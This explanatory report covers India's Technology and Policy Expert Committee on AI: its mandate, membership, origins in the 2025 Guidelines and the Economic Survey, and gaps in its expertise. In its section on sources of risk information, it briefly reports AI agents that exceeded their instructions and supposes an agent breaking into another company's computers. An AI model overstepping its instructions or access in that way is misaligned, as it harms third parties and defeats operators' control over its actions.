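# India's Technology and Policy Expert Committee on AI

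## What the committee is and whom it advises

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) is a six-member panel that advises the Indian government on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the central government's lead ministry for AI, created the committee by an order dated 13 April 2026 and announced it on 18 April. The committee advises the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a body of ministers and senior officials that MeitY set up by a separate order of the same date. It cannot make rules, impose fines or approve AI products.

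India has no dedicated AI law. On 5 November 2025 MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding policy document. According to the summary in Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), its drafters thought existing law could deal with many AI risks and recommended targeted amendments where it fell short. Because this approach divides responsibility for AI among many ministries and regulators, the drafters proposed one body to coordinate them and another to give that body expert advice. MeitY's two orders implemented the proposal with changes.

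MeitY's order *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) makes the ministry's Secretary, its most senior civil servant, the committee's chair. The other five members are Professor B. Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, Professor Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar, and one representative each from the industry bodies NASSCOM (software and services), the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT (hardware). MeitY's press release, carried in FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India’s AI Governance Architecture* (2026), called the committee a "standing expert advisory body". The order does not use the word "standing", though it sets no end date.

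### What an office memorandum can do

Both orders are office memoranda, which are written administrative orders that a ministry issues on its own authority, without an act of Parliament. According to the civil service's handbook, the *Central Secretariat Manual of Office Procedure* (2022) from the Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG), ministries generally use office memoranda to communicate decisions to other departments and to their own offices and employees, and to ask for or provide information. Ministries instead issue statutory rules by notification and announce important policy decisions by resolution, and both appear in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal. The manual's examples of matters for a resolution include the appointment of committees. Indian ministries often appoint committees by memorandum, so this one is not irregular, but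 a memorandum is about as light an instrument as MeitY could have used.

The order is short. It contains a table of members, six tasks, a line recording the minister's approval, and the signature of a deputy secretary, Ashma Gandhi. The copy list at the end covers the committee's chair and members, the private secretaries of MeitY's two ministers and of its Secretary, one other addressee at the ministry, and the office file. It does not include the other seven members of the Group that the committee is to advise, though they may well have received the order by another route.

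A memorandum of this kind can direct the ministry's own officials, but the government needs a statute, or rules under one, to place a duty on a company or a citizen. MeitY met this limit in March 2024, when it issued an advisory to online platforms about untested AI models, and lawyers and companies disputed its scope and legality. Such advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* pointed out, though they show how the government is thinking.

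Unlike the TPEC, a statutory regulator is created by an act of Parliament, which sets its mandate and powers. The Data Protection Board of India, for example, rests on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and enforces that law. Firms that ignore such a regulator risk a penalty, but they can ignore the TPEC without risk because it has no power to demand documents or inspect systems. The government must go back to Parliament to abolish a statutory regulator, whereas MeitY could dissolve or reshape the committee with a second memorandum. The manual makes it a routine duty of a ministry's internal efficiency staff to review whether its advisory committees should continue.

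### The AI Governance and Economic Group

MeitY announced the Group on 16 April 2026, two days before it announced the committee. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, chairs the Group. He also holds the railways and the information and broadcasting portfolios, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. His junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chairperson.

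MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) adds eight officials to the two ministers:

- the Principal Scientific Adviser, who is the government's chief science adviser, and the Chief Economic Adviser;
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank;
- the secretaries of the departments of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology;
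- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat;
- the Secretary of MeitY, as "member convener", the member who would ordinarily call the meetings.

Three of the ten come from MeitY. The ministries of external affairs, law and labour have no seat, although the Group's work concerns all three.

The Group's nine functions include aligning policy across ministries, departments and regulators, and overseeing national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors. It reviews existing mechanisms and issues guidelines to hold firms accountable for complying with local laws. It also studies emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments, and develops India's position and strategy on AI governance.

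The remaining four are about the economy. The Group promotes innovation and the use of AI in key sectors, draws up a ten-year roadmap for deployment with industry, and assesses AI's likely effects on the labour market. It also sorts uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether the data, skills, legal framework and workforce are ready. Much of this work responds to a call in the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review, for an authority that could align the spread of AI with employment conditions in India.

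In its announcement, MeitY called the Group the "apex inter-ministerial body" for AI governance. This title reflects the rank of the Group's members more than its legal powers. The Group has the same kind of memorandum as its legal basis as the committee does, and MeitY attached no penalty to any of the nine functions. The Group's guidelines would bind a company only if a ministry or regulator with statutory powers turned them into rules.

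### Who decides, who enforces and who advises

Under rules that the President of India issued in 1961, the minister in charge of a department decides the business allotted to it or directs how officials should. Some types of cases must go to the Cabinet or the Prime Minister, some require the department to consult other departments first, and only Parliament can pass or amend an act. Vaishnaw can therefore decide MeitY's business as its minister, but chairing the Group gives him no power over the finance ministry's business. Under the manual, deadlocked departments take the matter to the ministers concerned or to a forum such as the Committee of Secretaries, which the Cabinet Secretary heads.

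Enforcement is mainly the job of sectoral regulators. The Reserve Bank of India covers banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India covers securities markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India covers insurance. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, stated in December that these regulators remain responsible for enforcement and oversight within their legal mandates. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group AIGEG*, an article on the government's AI portal, repeated after the Group was formed that regulators keep their "domain-specific roles".

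The telecom and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board, among others, do not sit on the Group. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, called this a notable gap. The arrangement has some merit, since a regulator outside a minister's committee keeps some distance from the minister. But the Group's first function is to coordinate policy across bodies that include these regulators, and it will have to do so without them unless it invites them.

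The IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests AI systems and researches their safety. According to the Indian law firm JSA's (2025) reading of the Guidelines, the institute also assesses risks and drafts standards, while the committee offers expert input on frontier technologies, emerging risks and global policy. Both bodies are advisers and cannot compel anyone, and the institute has no seat of its own on the committee or the Group.

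Ajay Kumar Sood formally unveiled the Guidelines while he was Principal Scientific Adviser (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Under the Guidelines, the adviser was to chair the coordinating body, but in the Group that MeitY constituted, the adviser is an ordinary member.

### The six terms of reference

The TPEC's founding order gives it six terms of reference, or assigned tasks. MeitY introduced them with the words "shall include", so the ministry can add other tasks.

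1. **Supply the Group with expertise, so that it can do its work effectively.** This is the widest of the six. The other five do not mention jobs, the deployment roadmap or the sorting of AI uses, which make up much of the Group's remit. If the committee advises on those subjects, it will most naturally do so under this heading.
2. **Brief the Group on matters of national importance in AI policy and governance.** The order has no definition of such matters, and it is unclear whether the Group asks for a briefing or the committee volunteers one.
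3. **Provide inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI.** The committee is to tell the Group what AI systems have become able to do, or soon may. This is the most technical of the tasks.
4. **Identify potential risks and regulatory gaps.** A regulatory gap is a harm or activity that existing law does not cover, or covers unclearly. The Group has nearly the same task, with one addition, the need for legal amendments. Read together, the two orders have the committee find the gap and the Group consider whether the law should change.
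5. **Track global developments in AI policy and governance.** This means following what other governments and international bodies are doing.
6. **Provide inputs on India's diplomatic engagements on AI governance.** "Inputs" is the operative word. The Group develops the national position, and diplomats and ministers present it. When the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the head of India's delegation was Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, according to ANI's *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). His ministry belongs to neither the Group nor the committee.

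The first of these terms names the body the committee is to serve as the "AI Governance Group", but no body of that name exists. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) used that name for the group they paired with the expert committee. The order that created the actual Group has the same date, file number and signatory as the committee's order, but it uses the longer name, which includes "Economic". Someone probably carried the older wording over into the committee's order. The slip has no practical effect, because MeitY stated in its press release that the committee advises the AIGEG. However, it may help explain why the committee's tasks match the governance half of the Group's remit much better than the economic half.

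### From advice to action

The committee might conclude, for example, that Indian law does not settle whether the developer, the bank or the customer bears the loss when a bank's AI system makes a wrongful payment. The Guidelines had already identified liability across the chain of developers, deployers and users as unclear.

Finding the gap clearly falls within the fourth term of reference. The order has no working rules, so it is unclear how the six members would reach a common view. The committee's job also includes passing the finding to the Group, but MeitY set no timetable and did not specify whether the committee should report in writing or orally. The Secretary of MeitY, who chairs the committee, convenes the Group and is the only person who sits on both, would probably pass it on. Under the manual, the Secretary is also the minister's principal adviser on all policy within the ministry,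 so the committee's advice would reach Vaishnaw through an official who already advises him.

The Group could then take the matter up, since its own list of tasks includes regulatory gaps and legal amendments. It has no duty to do so, to reply to the committee, or to give reasons if it disagrees. But under ordinary procedure, officials are supposed to circulate a record after a meeting between departments, setting out the conclusions and which department must act on each.

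Beyond the Group, the orders provide only for coordination. The Group could ask the Reserve Bank to issue directions to banks, but the Reserve Bank would decide under its own statutes whether to do so. Changing a law would require the responsible ministry to draft a bill, consult other departments, obtain Cabinet approval and take the bill through Parliament. At each stage after the Group, someone with independent authority can change the proposal or drop it.

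Policy can also start without the committee. In late April 2026, unnamed officials said the Group was expected to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). The next public step came on 8 October, when Vaishnaw, the minister, said he would "request the department" to produce a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Neither order required him to consult the Group or the committee first. By 6 December the paper was late, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

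## Setting up the committee and choosing its members

The proposal for an expert committee took nearly two and a half years to become an order. It began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group on AI under Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser. *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the US–India business forum USISPF, dates the group to 9 November 2023 and lists its task as developing an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras headed the subcommittee that wrote the group's report on AI governance.

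Accounts differ on who created the subcommittee. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say the adviser's group did, while the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, credited MeitY. People close to the software industry helped shape the proposal from the start. Besides Ravindran, the subcommittee included Debjani Ghosh, then president of NASSCOM, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank that works with Indian software firms.

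### The draft of January 2025

MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in the first week of January 2025 and asked for comments by 27 January, but the consultation stayed open until 27 February, according to IndiaAI.

One of the two bodies the subcommittee proposed was an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group, which would bring together the ministries and regulators that deal with AI. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* described it as a permanent body that would meet regularly and include non-official members, such as industry experts and academics, alongside the officials. MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser's office could lead the effort, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025).

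The other body was a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY, the closest thing in the draft to the later TPEC. It would advise the coordination committee on technical matters, run a database of AI incidents, press companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency, and study whether technical tools could reduce AI risks. The subcommittee suggested staffing it with officials on loan from other departments and experts from industry. The TPEC descends from this proposal but is much smaller, and its six members, who have full-time jobs elsewhere, could not do the Secretariat's practical work.

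The subcommittee advised against making either body statutory at that stage because it thought the decision needed more analysis of gaps, requirements and possible unintended outcomes. MeitY followed this advice in 2026 when it created both bodies by office memorandum.

Some public comments addressed the secretariat directly. Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), a submission from an academic research group, supported the idea of coordination but pointed out that other organisations already maintained AI metrics and incident databases, which MeitY could use instead of building its own. It also asked for checks and balances on both bodies but did not specify any.

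The Centre for Internet & Society argued that if the secretariat sat inside MeitY, the officials working there would need safeguards for their autonomy. It accepted that industry experts were important for informed policy, but saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. To reduce that risk, it suggested capping the share of industry representatives, fully disclosing experts' affiliations, and giving civil society places on the body. These comments concerned an earlier body, but they apply at least as well to the committee that MeitY eventually appointed.

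### The drafting committee and the Guidelines

The consultation drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee, again chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final framework.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list eleven members of this committee, including its lead writer. Ghosh and Sharma returned. Ghosh was by now a fellow of NITI Aayog, as was Amlan Mohanty. Kalika Bali advised the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, on safe and trusted AI, and Rahul Matthan was a partner at the law firm Trilegal. Most of the others were officials from MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission and the telecommunications department. No member came from a consumer group, a trade union or a digital-rights organisation.

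MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a newspaper report carried by LexisNexis, called the document a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft. The tone had changed. The subcommittee had called harm mitigation the core regulatory principle, although it also warned that regulation imposes costs on everyone. The drafting committee adopted seven principles from a Reserve Bank of India panel, including "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

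The drafters also dropped the Technical Secretariat and divided much of its work between two bodies. The new Technology and Policy Expert Committee, "a small group of experts" that MeitY would set up, was to give advice. The AI Safety Institute was to handle research, testing and the drafting of standards, have its own secretariat, and supply the committee with risk assessments and policy recommendations. This division makes sense in principle, since six part-time advisers can do useful work if a staffed institute prepares their material, but it makes the committee depend heavily on an institute it does not control.

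In the January draft, outside experts could have been members of the coordinating body. The Guidelines, which revised that draft, suggested only public institutions as members and placed outside experts on a separate committee that could brief the body.

### How the Group changed between the proposal and the order

The India AI Governance Guidelines put both bodies at the top of their list of short-term actions, and MeitY created them a little over five months later. The coordinating body had a longer name and a rather different membership than the guidelines had proposed.

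| | AIGG, as the Guidelines proposed it (November 2025) | AIGEG, as MeitY constituted it (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for electronics and IT |
| Vice-chair | None | Minister of state for electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY; home affairs; external affairs; science and technology; telecommunications | MeitY; science and technology; telecommunications; economic affairs |
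| Security | Through the home ministry | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecom and competition regulators; Data Protection Board; sectoral bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India and the Securities and Exchange Board of India | None |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog; office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog; Principal Scientific Adviser; Chief Economic Adviser |
| Work on jobs | None listed | Three of nine functions |

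The proposed list was labelled illustrative, so MeitY was free to depart from it, and it gave no reasons in the order for doing so. One advantage of replacing the Principal Scientific Adviser with a minister is that other departments are more likely to cooperate with a member of the government than with a scientist who advises it. But the minister, unlike the adviser, runs the ministry responsible for promoting India's technology industry.

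The National Security Council Secretariat, which supports the government's main forum on security, partly makes up for the loss of the home ministry because it can bring intelligence and strategic assessments to the Group. But the home ministry, which is responsible for internal security and policing policy, would have known more about fraud, deepfakes and other AI-enabled crime.

### What the Economic Survey added

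The committee's economic members and its functions on jobs clearly trace back to a proposal in the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey, published early in 2026, between the Guidelines and the orders. In the Survey's chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the ministry's economists called for an AI Economic Council to set the pace at which India adopts AI.

The economists based their argument on the labour market. India has a large workforce, much of it in informal jobs, and a thin safety net. Automating faster than the economy can create other work could be destabilising, but adopting AI too slowly may keep firms unproductive. The economists therefore wanted a body that would work with companies on a ten-year roadmap showing which jobs AI would affect, where losses would be concentrated, and how much work AI would automate and how much it would only assist.

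They supported this concern with an analysis of American data from March 2016 to July 2025. In professional, business and information services, the same increase in output came with less employment growth after December 2022 than before, a change they did not find in the rest of the private sector. They described this as a structural change that coincided with the spread of generative AI and did not claim that AI had caused it. This is modest evidence for a large institution, though the case for planning ahead does not depend on it alone.

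Parts of the five principles meant to guide the council reappear in MeitY's order. The Survey called for AI uses to be sorted into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", and MeitY gave the Group nearly the same three categories. The Survey also called for labour impacts to be assessed in advance, with plans that allowed for informal work, differences in skill and regional variation, and the order gives the Group a similar function. The first six of the Group's nine functions come almost word for word from the Guidelines and the last three from the Survey.

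The two seats for economic officials fit the same pattern. One goes to the Chief Economic Adviser, who oversees the writing of the Survey, and the other to the Department of Economic Affairs, the part of the finance ministry where his economists work.

The Survey also proposed that major AI deployments show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit, and it called for strict limits on surveillance misuse, the monitoring of workers and opaque decisions. The order has no direct counterpart to either proposal. Under the Survey's plan, the council would also have aligned AI with education and skills policy, but no education, skills or labour official sits on the Group.

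Above all, the council was to be "separate from the Governance Council". *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, an article on the government information portal Vikaspedia, presented the Group as formally carrying out the recommendations of both documents. The Group did take on many of the recommended tasks, but MeitY merged two bodies that the finance ministry's economists had wanted to keep apart. A single body can settle conflicts between growth and jobs without passing them back and forth, but the minister whose department promotes AI now also chairs the body that may recommend deferring it.

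The merger also helps explain why the expert committee's tasks fit only the governance half of the Group's work. MeitY added the economic half but kept the tasks that the Guidelines had set out for the committee before the merger.

### The missing regulators

The most persistent criticism of the Group is about who is not on it. The largest departure from the proposal is the absence of regulators, which Nadkarni called a notable gap. An opinion piece in ThePrint in April 2026 welcomed the Group as "better late than never" but objected that the defence ministry had no seat, and argued that "coordination is not the same as command".

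The critics objected that regulators would be absent when the Group settled a common policy, although they would later have to apply it. The closest thing to an official response is IndiaAI's statement that the Group keeps policy and oversight aligned across sectors while regulators retain their own roles. That addresses the concern that the Group might take over the regulators' powers, but not their absence from its decisions.

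Size may partly explain why the regulators have no seats. The drafters wanted a "small and effective decision-making body", yet they named fourteen institutions as possible members and ended the list of regulators with "etc." A group of ten is easier to convene. MeitY could have kept the Group small and still drawn on regulatory experience by giving the regulators one or two rotating seats, or by putting a former regulator on the expert committee. It did neither, so the committee's advice is now one of the few formal ways that knowledge of how regulation works in practice might reach the Group.

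### The six members

Whoever is Secretary of MeitY chairs the committee, so a transfer or retirement would change the chair without a new order. S. Krishnan, a career civil servant, held the post in October 2026. The Centre for Internet & Society noted that in January 2025 he said the government was in no hurry to proceed with a planned Digital India Act or a regulatory framework for AI, and that existing law was sufficient for now. But in his foreword to the Guidelines, he warned that without strong trust and safety measures, the government's spending on AI infrastructure and applications might impede adoption.

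B. Ravindran is the committee's main link to the earlier drafting work. He heads IIT Madras's department of data science and AI and its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), and his research is largely in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He led both the subcommittee and the drafting committee, so he probably knows the reasoning behind India's approach better than anyone else outside government. The drawback is that he now helps judge whether a framework he wrote is working. His outside roles, listed in CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, include a World Economic Forum council on AI in India that the forum convenes jointly with MeitY. He also holds a United Nations appointment on AI.

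Rajat Moona directs IIT Gandhinagar, a public engineering institute in Gujarat. He is a computer scientist who has worked on operating systems, computer security and the standards behind India's smart-card driving licences. He earlier ran the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a research organisation under MeitY, and was the first director of IIT Bhilai. He has done less AI research than Ravindran but has more experience building technology for the government.

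MeitY gave the other three seats to organisations. The order does not name their representatives, and no later announcement appears to either. An association could therefore send an engineer, a lawyer or a lobbyist, and possibly a different person each time.

NASSCOM, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, is the main trade body for India's technology services industry. Its members include Indian outsourcing firms, start-ups and the Indian operations of foreign companies. Amazon Web Services, Google, Larsen & Toubro and Tata Communications were among the eleven member organisations at a meeting of its data-centre group, according to a NASSCOM policy update.

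NASSCOM founded the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) in 2008 as a non-profit body working on privacy and cybersecurity. DSCI publishes guidance, runs training and has taught police officers to investigate cybercrime. The two organisations have different specialities, but they still work closely together and don't count as two independent voices.

MAIT, originally the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology, represents Indian and foreign companies that make computers, components and other hardware. Its connection with AI policy is the least obvious, but access to processors is a central constraint on India's AI plans, and MAIT's members know the supply chain.

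### Matching the seats to the expertise

The Guidelines suggested that the committee's members have experience in fields such as the five below. Knowing who the industry representatives are could change some of the entries, so the table counts only what the order and the members' known careers support.

| Field of expertise | Seats that supply it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development in frontier technologies | Ravindran | Covered, from academia |
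| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Ravindran and Moona; probably some of the industry seats | Covered |
| Law and public policy on emerging technologies | Ravindran, through his drafting work; perhaps the associations' policy staff | Partly covered |
| Public administration | Secretary of MeitY; Moona, as head of public institutions | Covered |
| National security, including law enforcement | None; DSCI comes closest | Empty |

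Even in the first field, no named member has spent a career at one of the few large companies abroad that train the most capable AI systems. Academic researchers in India can study advanced models and build smaller ones, but the finance ministry's Economic Survey calls the skill of building the most capable models "underground knowledge", which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. NASSCOM could fill the gap by sending someone from one of its larger members, but the order does not require it to.

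The gap in legal expertise is more serious, because one of the committee's six tasks is to identify regulatory gaps. If an AI tool for screening job applicants consistently ranks women lower, an engineer can establish that it happens and explain why. Deciding whether the law has a gap also requires knowing which equality and labour statutes apply to private employers, what a rejected applicant would have to prove, and whether she could obtain the evidence. The drafting committee had Matthan, a technology lawyer, to help with such questions, but MeitY appointed no one with his background to the TPEC by name. The Secretary can consult the ministry's own legal staff, but they are not independent experts.

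National security is the only field with no clear representative. DSCI's work on cybersecurity overlaps with it, but protecting companies' data is a different job from assessing military uses of AI or foreign disinformation. MeitY may have thought the National Security Council Secretariat's seat on the Group was enough. But the drafters had a use for such expertise on the committee itself, because they suggested that law enforcement agencies work with it and the AI Safety Institute on using reports of AI incidents to develop risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

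MeitY described the membership more narrowly than the drafters' list did. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports that the ministry referred to experts from "academic research, the technology industry and digital policy". The first two fields are easy to match to seats, but the third is harder unless it means the Secretary or the associations' policy staff.

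The order also reserves no seat for civil society, so no member has the job of speaking for consumers, workers or people harmed by automated decisions. Nor does the committee have a labour economist, even though three of the Group's nine functions concern jobs. The drafters had not asked for either kind of member. The Chief Economic Adviser can bring labour expertise to the Group directly, but if the Group asks the committee how quickly call centres or back offices will automate, the members best placed to answer will be those representing the companies doing the automating.

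### The debate over the industry seats

Trade associations hold three of the committee's six seats, or three of the five besides the chair's. Including them makes sense because companies know what they are building, what it costs and what their customers use it for, and officials often do not. The Guidelines acknowledge that regulators did not fully understand the relationships among the firms that develop, adapt and deploy AI.

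India's light-touch approach strengthens the argument. The Guidelines rely heavily on voluntary commitments, which work only if companies accept them. An association can warn the government early that a proposed commitment is impractical, and later persuade its members to honour those it helped write. The Internet Governance Project went further, arguing that private actors can govern much of AI themselves. It expected developers and their customers to settle many liability questions by contract, and wanted the state to concentrate on applications that could do serious damage.

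Choosing associations over individual companies also has some merit, because a seat for Google or Tata would have given one firm privileged access, while an association has to balance the interests of many. In addition, the committee has only an advisory role.

The first argument against including trade associations is that their representatives answer to members who pay for representation, whereas a professor on an expert panel is supposed to give a personal judgement. Nasscom, for example, said its data-centre group would give governments and regulators technical and business insights, and would also focus on the "common asks of industry", including power, telecom and taxation. Both activities are legitimate, but others on the expert committee would have trouble telling the insights from the requests.

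The choice of members could matter for copyright policy, for example. The Guidelines suggested that India might amend its copyright law to let companies train AI models on large amounts of protected material, with safeguards for the owners. Many software companies would gain from a broad exception, while much of the cost would fall on authors, musicians and publishers, who have no seat on the committee. If the committee reported a gap in the existing law that needed fixing, the Group would be hearing mainly from one side of a commercial dispute.

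Companies do not always share the same interests, which complicates both cases. The Economic Survey proposes that companies using Indian personal data on a large scale keep a mirrored copy in India. This would raise costs for firms that train models on the data and bring business to firms that store it. NASSCOM has members of both kinds. Its representative might describe the disagreement fairly to the committee, or might offer only a bland position that all the members could accept, which would be less informative.

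The committee should take particular care with industry evidence on safety. The finance ministry's economists cited AI Lab Watch, an independent organisation that examines AI companies' safety claims. It found that large developers did not clearly explain how they tested their models, and that they interpreted the results in dubious ways. The economists concluded that India needed its own safety institute and that evaluation results should be public. If they are right, the committee should not depend on companies' representatives to tell it what their products can do, and should check their claims against the AI Safety Institute's tests.

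The industry seats are easier to defend for some of the committee's tasks than for others. The Group needs the associations' information on new capabilities, hardware and whether a rule is practical, and would struggle to get it elsewhere. But when the committee considers regulatory gaps, the associations' representatives would be advising on whether their own members should face new duties. The only other members besides the chair are two academics, so the committee has little to balance the representatives' advice.

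The founding order contains none of the safeguards that the Centre for Internet & Society proposed in 2025 for this situation. Capping industry members or adding a seat for civil society would require changing the membership, which MeitY could do with another memorandum. Disclosure would be easier, and the ministry could start by publishing the names and employers of the three representatives.

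## Briefing the Group on AI capabilities and risks

In practice, briefing the Group, reporting on new AI capabilities and identifying risks are one job, which is to tell two ministers and eight officials what the newest AI systems can do and what that means for India. MeitY described the committee's work as turning technical and policy issues into "actionable insights" in a press release carried by FinTech BizNews.

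Suppose a company announces a model that finds security flaws in software. The committee would need to learn how often the model succeeds, on what kind of software, at what cost and with how much human help. It would then have to work out which Indian systems run similar software and how much damage an attack on them could do. Finally, it would have to give ministers a decision they can take, such as whether to pay for urgent repairs to government systems, because a list of test scores or a general warning that AI is dangerous would be of little use to them.

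As a committee, the six members cannot test models themselves. In the founding order, MeitY gave them no laboratory or staff and did not tell any other body to send them information. The Guidelines had assumed that others would supply that information.

### Six categories of risk

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* sort the risks of AI into six categories, which are the nearest thing the committee has to a checklist:

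- malicious uses, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks with AI tools, and the deliberate corruption of a model or its training data;
- bias and discrimination, for example when an employer relies on inaccurate data and someone loses a job or the chance of one;
- transparency failures, such as using people's personal data to develop a system without their consent;
- systemic risks, meaning disruption to the supply of AI because of market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation;
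- loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety;
- threats to national security, including disinformation campaigns, attacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

The drafters also singled out children, because recommendation engines can exploit them, and women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes.

The categories overlap considerably. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is both a malicious use and a threat to national security, and it also involves a systemic risk if a foreign government has blocked the model that could have helped defend the grid. The categories also do not help the committee decide which risks deserve a minister's time, because the drafters did not rank them by likelihood or severity. They left that to a future risk assessment framework for India, which they listed as a short-term action.

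The India AI Governance Guidelines call for a risk assessment framework based on evidence of actual harm. This is a sensible way to keep speculation out of policy, but it works badly for new capabilities, which have no record of harm when they first appear. The guidelines also recommend horizon-scanning and scenario planning to anticipate such developments, but list both as long-term actions.

### Where the information should come from

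The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was to be the main source. The drafters wanted it to send risk assessments, policy recommendations, and updates on whether companies were complying with their obligations and commitments. Because many of the commitments are voluntary, the updates would depend heavily on what companies chose to disclose. The drafters wanted companies to publish transparency reports and to share sensitive ones confidentially with regulators.

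The drafters proposed a national database of AI incidents as another source of information. It would use a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that covers events where an AI system leads to harm such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. A central system would draw on smaller databases kept by regulators and other authorised bodies, all in a common format. Organisations could report confidentially and without fear of penalties, and a secure part of the system would hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. Over time, policymakers would see which harms recurred and why.

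The database was probably not in use by the autumn of 2026. The Guidelines' action plan scheduled the groundwork for the short term and the working system for the medium term. In September, reporters asked MeitY whether it would tighten incident notification after several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), unnamed ministry sources replied that the existing duty to report cyber incidents already covered such cases, and that the ministry was tightening the norms, deadlines and content of reports. If a dedicated AI database had already been collecting these cases, the sources would probably have mentioned it.

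CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, is the one body clearly in operation. The drafters wanted to use its reporting system to monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. CERT-In is part of MeitY, so the ministry's Secretary, who chairs the committee, could easily pass on what it learns.

But CERT-In's reports would give the committee only some of the information it needs. They would not cover a bank's AI system turning down applicants of a particular caste, because that is not a cyber incident. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, an ordinary cyber report would mainly explain which system the agent breached and how. To judge the risk of losing control of AI, the committee would also need to know what the agent's operators had told it to do and why their safeguards failed.

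The least developed idea is that law enforcement agencies might help the committee and the institute study risks to sensitive sectors. The text provides only that the agencies "may" collaborate. There is no public sign that this work has begun, and the committee has no police or security member to start it.

### The AI Safety Institute in 2026

IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced in January 2025 that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute. It has a "hub and spoke" structure, in which a central office assigns projects to partner institutions. IndiaAI expected these partners to include universities, start-ups, companies and government departments. The call for partners closed on 9 June 2025, according to a fundsforNGOs listing, and each successful applicant was to set up an AISI cell for the work it received.

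It is unclear whether the institute is fully established. MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan wrote in his November 2025 foreword to the Guidelines that the Mission had already "instituted" it, and Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) also described it as established. But Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that on 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that the Mission intended to add more once the institute was formally constituted. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had argued that if India waited, other countries would define AI safety for the developing world.

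Most likely, the institute exists as a research programme with projects and a plan for partners, but was at best just becoming a separate organisation some 20 months after its announcement. There are no readily available figures for its staff or selected partners, or results from any test it has run on a leading AI model.

The spread-out structure has advantages for research. The Mission can use existing laboratories, and a partner that knows an Indian language or a particular industry can design better tests than a central office could. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of the testing firm AiEnsured, told Business Standard that tests for India should take account of regional accents, caste, religion and income. His firm would presumably benefit from more testing, but his point is sound because a foreign evaluator is unlikely to check for all of these.

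The same structure is less suited to an emergency. When a company releases a powerful new model, the Group may need an assessment within days, and research partners working on agreed projects are not set up to provide one. Their projects may also cover different subjects from the ones the Group needs assessed. When the Guidelines were drafted, the technical work the Mission supported included reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The committee could not have used any of this work to judge how well a model could attack a bank.

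Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the October event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", a standard set of tests for comparing models. The committee's B. Ravindran has also spoken of a shortage of test data and benchmarks for the developing world. One response is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice that came out of India's AI summit in February 2026. In June, Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough money to develop new tools and would start as a repository for tools made by others.

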